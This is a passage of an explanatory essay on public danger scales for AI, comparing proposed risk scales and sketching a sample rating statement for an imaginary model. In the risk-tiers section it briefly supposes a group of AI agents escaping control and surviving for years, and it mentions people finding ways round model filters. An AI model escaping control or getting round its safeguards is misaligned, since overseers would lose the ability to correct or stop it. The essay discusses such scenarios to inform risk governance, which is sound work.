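The decision rule suggests that officials should require a lower probability to continue an alarm than to raise one. In the earlier example, raising the alarm makes sense above 9 per cent. Once the alarm is public, most of the damage a false alarm does to credibility has already occurred. If continuing would add no further damage, it makes sense to maintain the response until the probability falls below 2 per cent. The gap between the two thresholds also prevents the alarm from switching on and off every time an estimate moves between 8 and 10 per cent.

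An alert that stays in place for a long time, as the US terrorism alert did at yellow, gives people little reason to pay attention. An expiry date helps, but a danger should not disappear from the record because a committee failed to meet. It would be safer to let burdensome restrictions expire unless someone renews them, and to keep the finding of danger public until new evidence replaces it.

Officials can also stand down too early when an improvement is temporary, as it was in Gaza. Supplies rose after an alert and malnutrition eased, but then supplies fell again. In December 2025 the IPC Famine Review Committee still considered Gaza at risk of famine. If the cause of a danger can return within weeks, one good month is not enough reason to stand down, and officials should ask whether the cause has gone or only paused.

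Whether an AI danger level can be lowered depends on what it measures. Hunger can fall, but a finished model keeps its dangerous abilities, so a correct capability rating would normally be permanent. A rating could be lowered for two main reasons. Better tests may show that the original rating was wrong, which is most likely if that rating was precautionary. Or the scale's owners may decide that the ability has become less dangerous, for instance because software companies have fixed the flaws a model could exploit. The owners should say which reason applies, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a correction from a relaxed standard.

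The restrictions on a model can end before its danger rating does if new safeguards have reduced the danger from using it. Someone should test those safeguards first and state what result would bring the restrictions back. A company that has published a model's weights has fewer options, because it can tighten the rules on its own service but can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded or make people keep the safeguards on them.

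## Would a single public scale for AI danger work?

Before officials can raise or lower an AI danger level, someone has to define the levels. Researchers have proposed several scales, none official. Depending on the scale, the rating covers humanity's prospects over a century, a list of possible threats, a particular AI system, or harm that has already happened.

### The proposals

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a six-colour scale, from white to purple, for dangers that could kill much or all of humanity. They modelled it on the Torino scale for asteroids. The colour depends mainly on how likely the danger is to wipe out humanity within 100 years. Because such estimates are rough, they suggest wide probability bands, each with an upper limit 100 times its lower limit.

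They also convert smaller disasters into the same unit by assuming that a catastrophe that kills a billion people has at least a 1 per cent chance of leading to extinction. A 20 per cent chance of such a catastrophe would therefore count as at least a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction.

Expert estimates for AI range from "impossible" to "inevitable", so a probability band is little help. In an online post about the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger explain that in such cases the colour shows how much prevention a danger needs. They rate AI red, nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

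This way of rating poorly understood risks is circular. If experts rate AI red because it needs urgent prevention, the red rating adds no further reason for urgent prevention. The scale also covers AI as a whole over a century, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's.

In 2023, the particle physicist Tommaso Dorigo suggested a Torino scale for AI on the website Science 2.0. He listed seven threats, from students' use of chatbots for homework to a superintelligence hostile to humanity, and combined the likelihood and severity of each into a score of up to 10. Any threat to humanity's existence scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01 per cent, and 9 otherwise. Threats that could cause major disruption score from 4 to 8. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore ranks above a probable major disruption, and a hostile superintelligence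 could never score below 9.

Dorigo calls his likelihoods "totally arbitrary" and warns against using them to allocate resources. He wanted people to argue about the numbers, and the scale is useful for that.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. Its tiers rate individual AI systems by expected harm, which depends on probability and severity, and each tier has safeguards that the developer must apply. In one example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable.

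Where nobody can estimate a probability, Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower tiers. For loss of control, the top tier might be a group of AI agents that escapes and survives for years, while a lower tier might be an escape that staff end within days. If scenarios don't work either, they would base the tiers on capability tests. This is the most practical of the proposals, but the scale is unfinished because others would have to set the actual cut-offs.

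The fourth scale rates harm from past incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to read incident reports and score ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and invasion of privacy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows the scores, which run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a score one or two points away from a human's. An error of that size is large on a five-point scale, though probably tolerable for spotting broad trends.

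This scale covers only reported harm, so a dangerous model that nobody has misused yet would have no score. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) grades incidents and hazards separately. The top grade is "disaster" for incidents and "serious hazard" for hazards.

### Too many kinds of risk for one number

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, including fraud, job losses and weapons. A single danger level would somehow have to combine all 24.

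An average would hide the worst danger among the mild ones. The nuclear scale avoids this by using the highest of its three measures, which is the best argument that one number can cover several things. But with 24 risks, the highest rating would almost always be high. Suppose each risk is at the top level one day in ten, independently of the others. At least one would be at the top level on 92 per cent of days, and the public would learn to ignore the scale, as it did with the US terrorism alert.

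Combining the ratings also means deciding which harms are equally bad. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for deaths. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts in the survey used a version of the same scale but had to give each risk the highest level that any type of harm could reach. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the survey, starts level 5 at more than a million deaths or $100 billion of financial loss, which would make a life worth $100,000 if the two were equivalent.

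*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has the same difficulty with its six levels of harm. For relations between countries, level 1 is a disagreement that leads to small trade sanctions and level 6 is nuclear war. The scale also has columns for deaths, damage and lost jobs, so someone has to decide how many lost jobs should get the same level as a border skirmish.

These problems weaken the case for an overall number but not for separate ratings. At a 2026 meeting, Yoshua Bengio argued for assessing each capability separately because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*.

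### Companies can respond to their ratings

A public danger rating may change an AI company's plans, whereas an asteroid's rating has no effect on its course. The company could advertise a top rating for cyberattacks to customers who want the most powerful security tool. Competitors could aim for a higher rating, and thieves would know which model to steal.

Critics have long argued that talk of catastrophe feeds hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted investment and the resulting boom made people more worried. This is plausible, but it doesn't show what an official top rating would do, because no AI model has ever had one. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical, so a frightening label does not necessarily prevent a launch.

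The best reply is that a hazard made by people can be reduced by giving them a reason to reduce it. Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier, or set an acceptable level of risk and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. Under the second approach, a company that invented a better safeguard could release its model sooner.

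Publishing two ratings would also help, one for what the model can do and one for the danger that remains with its safeguards on. A company might still boast about the first, but it would want the second to be low. Outsiders would have to check the second rating, because Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be especially severe for the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk.

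### Ratings that go out of date

Governments face what UNRIC's *AI explained* calls an "evidence dilemma". They need reliable evidence before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they get it. Wright reports that the UN AI Panel also expects today's safeguards to become obsolete soon.

A model can become more dangerous after it is finished if someone finds a new way around its safeguards, connects it to better software, or starts using it for attacks. Caputo and colleagues propose reviewing the model again after changes like these. To save time, evaluators could group similar older models and retest one from each group.

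Caputo and colleagues would also assign a preliminary tier before training begins, because developers can often predict a model's general abilities from its planned computing power and data. They would check the tier several times afterwards. They recommend a safety buffer for borderline cases. If a higher tier starts at a test score of 60 and the test can be wrong by 8 points, any model that scores 52 or more would go in the higher tier.

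A thorough review would still be slow, so each rating would have to state which version reviewers tested and when the rating expires. The United Nations describes its AI panel as a body "designed to move with the technology", but the panel took ten weeks over the Hugging Face breach, which would be too long for a review of a new model.

### No past catastrophes to learn from

Seismologists can compare a new earthquake with thousands of old ones, but there have been no AI catastrophes to use for comparison. Their absence so far is not very reassuring, because even if the chance of one were 50 per cent every year, four years would pass without any about 6 per cent of the time. Turchin and Denkenberger add that extinction can never appear in a historical record, because nobody would survive to write it.

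The asteroid scale does not depend on past disasters because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit and the energy of an impact. No comparable calculation exists for how people will misuse an AI model.

Other industries learn from smaller failures. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how a nuclear company in Connecticut told the US regulator in 2024 that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours. American rules for biological research also cover any escape of an organism, such as a spill, even if nobody could have fallen ill. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) says that aviation investigators must examine near misses without assigning blame, which gives people less reason to hide them.

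One public database lists more than 1,000 small AI failures, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). These are probably most informative about cyberattacks, because Caputo and colleagues expect attacks on weak systems to appear before attacks on strong ones. There may be no such warning for biological weapons, since the first engineered pathogen to escape or be released could cause a pandemic.

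Forecasts can partly fill the gap, and people can check them later. In the MIT survey, the average expert estimate for 18 of the 24 risks was at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. If those estimates are right, the expected result is catastrophes in about two of the 18 categories, though one event could count in several. Having none would be only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because 18 independent risks of exactly 10 per cent each would produce no catastrophe about 15 per cent of the time.

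### Would a scale spread fear?

Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN AI Panel, told reporters on 21 September 2026 that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). A journalist had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by 2030. Barral wanted scientists to establish what they know and what they don't.

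Barral did not mention policy or a danger scale, but the concern could apply to one. A government that announced "level 5" could frighten voters into demanding hasty rules, or draw money away from problems that AI already causes. Barral works for a company that such a scale would rate, which is a reason to treat the argument with caution but not to reject it. Bengio, who does not work for a developer, made a similar point at the same event: "someone else can also shout very loudly".

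Other officials think strong warnings are justified. Two weeks earlier, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had said that unchecked AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" and called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety (Raja, 2026, *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*).

The best evidence on whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms comes from an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. It involved 10,800 people, according to Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed supply of worry. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large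 Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show how institutions, which do have fixed budgets, divide their money and attention.

Too little public attention can also distort policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds that most people favour strong AI regulation but rank it low among their concerns, and argues that this leaves politicians and lobbyists to decide the outcome. A danger scale could give the public regular news about AI that doesn't depend on alarming speeches. It would need low levels that officials actually use, because otherwise every announcement would be a warning.

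### Three ways to publish a danger level

Suppose an imaginary company, Northfield, builds a model called Larch 3, and reviewers rate it on a scale from 1 to 4. They could publish the result in three ways:

| Design | What the public would see | What would still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| One overall level | Larch 3 is at level 3 | Which danger this refers to, how strong the evidence is and whether it is still current |
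| Separate levels | Cyberattacks 3, loss of control 2, manipulation 1, biological weapons not classified | How strong the evidence is and whether it is still current |
| Written statement | A level for each danger, with the confidence in it and an expiry date | Little, for anyone who reads it all |

A single overall level is the easiest to remember and to write into law. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, proposed tiers of this kind based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that are weak in all three are in the lowest tier, which has no requirements, and those that are strong in any one are in the next. A simple robot that works for weeks without supervision could therefore share a tier with a brilliant chess program, though they could cause very different kinds of harm.

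An overall level can also stay the same while the danger changes. If the next version of Larch fell to level 2 for cyberattacks but rose to level 3 for biological weapons, its overall level would still be 3. Banks could ease their precautions slightly and health agencies would need to prepare, but neither would learn this from the overall level.

A separate level for each danger solves that problem and is still short enough for a news report. But "cyberattacks 3" looks equally reliable whether it is based on a year of testing or one afternoon. A written statement can show the difference but is longer. Journalists will shorten it, so its first sentence should make sense alone and name the company, the danger and the level.

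The written statement is the best of the three designs, and it can include the separate levels. An overall level would add little except a headline, and many people would probably remember only that.

### A statement about Larch 3

A short statement about the model's most serious danger might read:

> Northfield's AI model Larch 3 has reached level 3 of 4 for cyberattacks. A level 3 model can break into well-defended systems when an expert directs it, and a level 4 model can do so alone. We have high confidence that Larch 3 has reached level 3, because outside testers watched it break into two of five test systems. We have low confidence that it is below level 4, because although it failed all five times it worked alone, the testers had only nine days. We do not estimate the probability that someone will use it for a serious attack. These ratings apply to the version of 1 February 2027 with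 its filters off. With the filters on, it refused 96 of 100 requests for help with attacks. We have not classified it for biological weapons, because Northfield did not allow a trial. This statement expires on 1 June 2027. We will review it sooner if someone finds a way round the filters or gives the model much better tools. If we have not finished a new review by the expiry date, the finding will stay public, marked "out of date".

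The statement gives two confidence levels because two successes show that the model has reached level 3, while five failures are only weak evidence that it has not reached level 4. A single rating of "medium confidence" would hide this difference in the strength of the evidence.

Reviewers could fill in some parts of such a statement today:

| Part | Could someone fill it in today? |
|---|---|
| Company, model and version | Yes |
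| Kind of danger | Yes, because company frameworks and the EU's code already list similar dangers |
| Level | Only on the developer's own scale |
| Test results | Yes, if outsiders have had enough access |
| Confidence | Yes, as a judgement by experts |
| Probability of serious harm | Not for most dangers |
| Expiry date | Yes, though the choice of date would be partly a guess |
| Name of the public body responsible | No |

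The most important missing part is a set of levels defined the same way for every company. OpenAI could describe Larch 3 with its own High and Critical thresholds, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Reviewers could therefore agree on what the tests found and still have no common level to assign.

Cyberattacks may be the first AI danger whose probability can be estimated. Companies and governments have recorded cyberattacks for decades, so Caputo and colleagues think analysts could measure how much AI adds to the usual number. They consider the severity of a loss of control much harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely. Until those estimates improve, reviewers would have to leave the probability out.

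The expiry date in the example is four months after the test, which matches the faster of the two doubling times the UN AI Panel cited for software tasks. Four months is a reasonable starting point, but the doubling time measures progress in new models, and nobody knows how quickly a rating for an existing model goes out of date. If reviewers retested a few models every month for a year, they could replace the guess with a measured figure.

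No public body has the job of issuing the statement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the panel existed, suggested that one of the panel's working groups could agree on a definition of risk and propose thresholds. The panel must not prescribe policy, but it could define what a level 3 model can do without saying whether a company should be allowed to sell one. Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public, not companies, should decide how much risk to accept.
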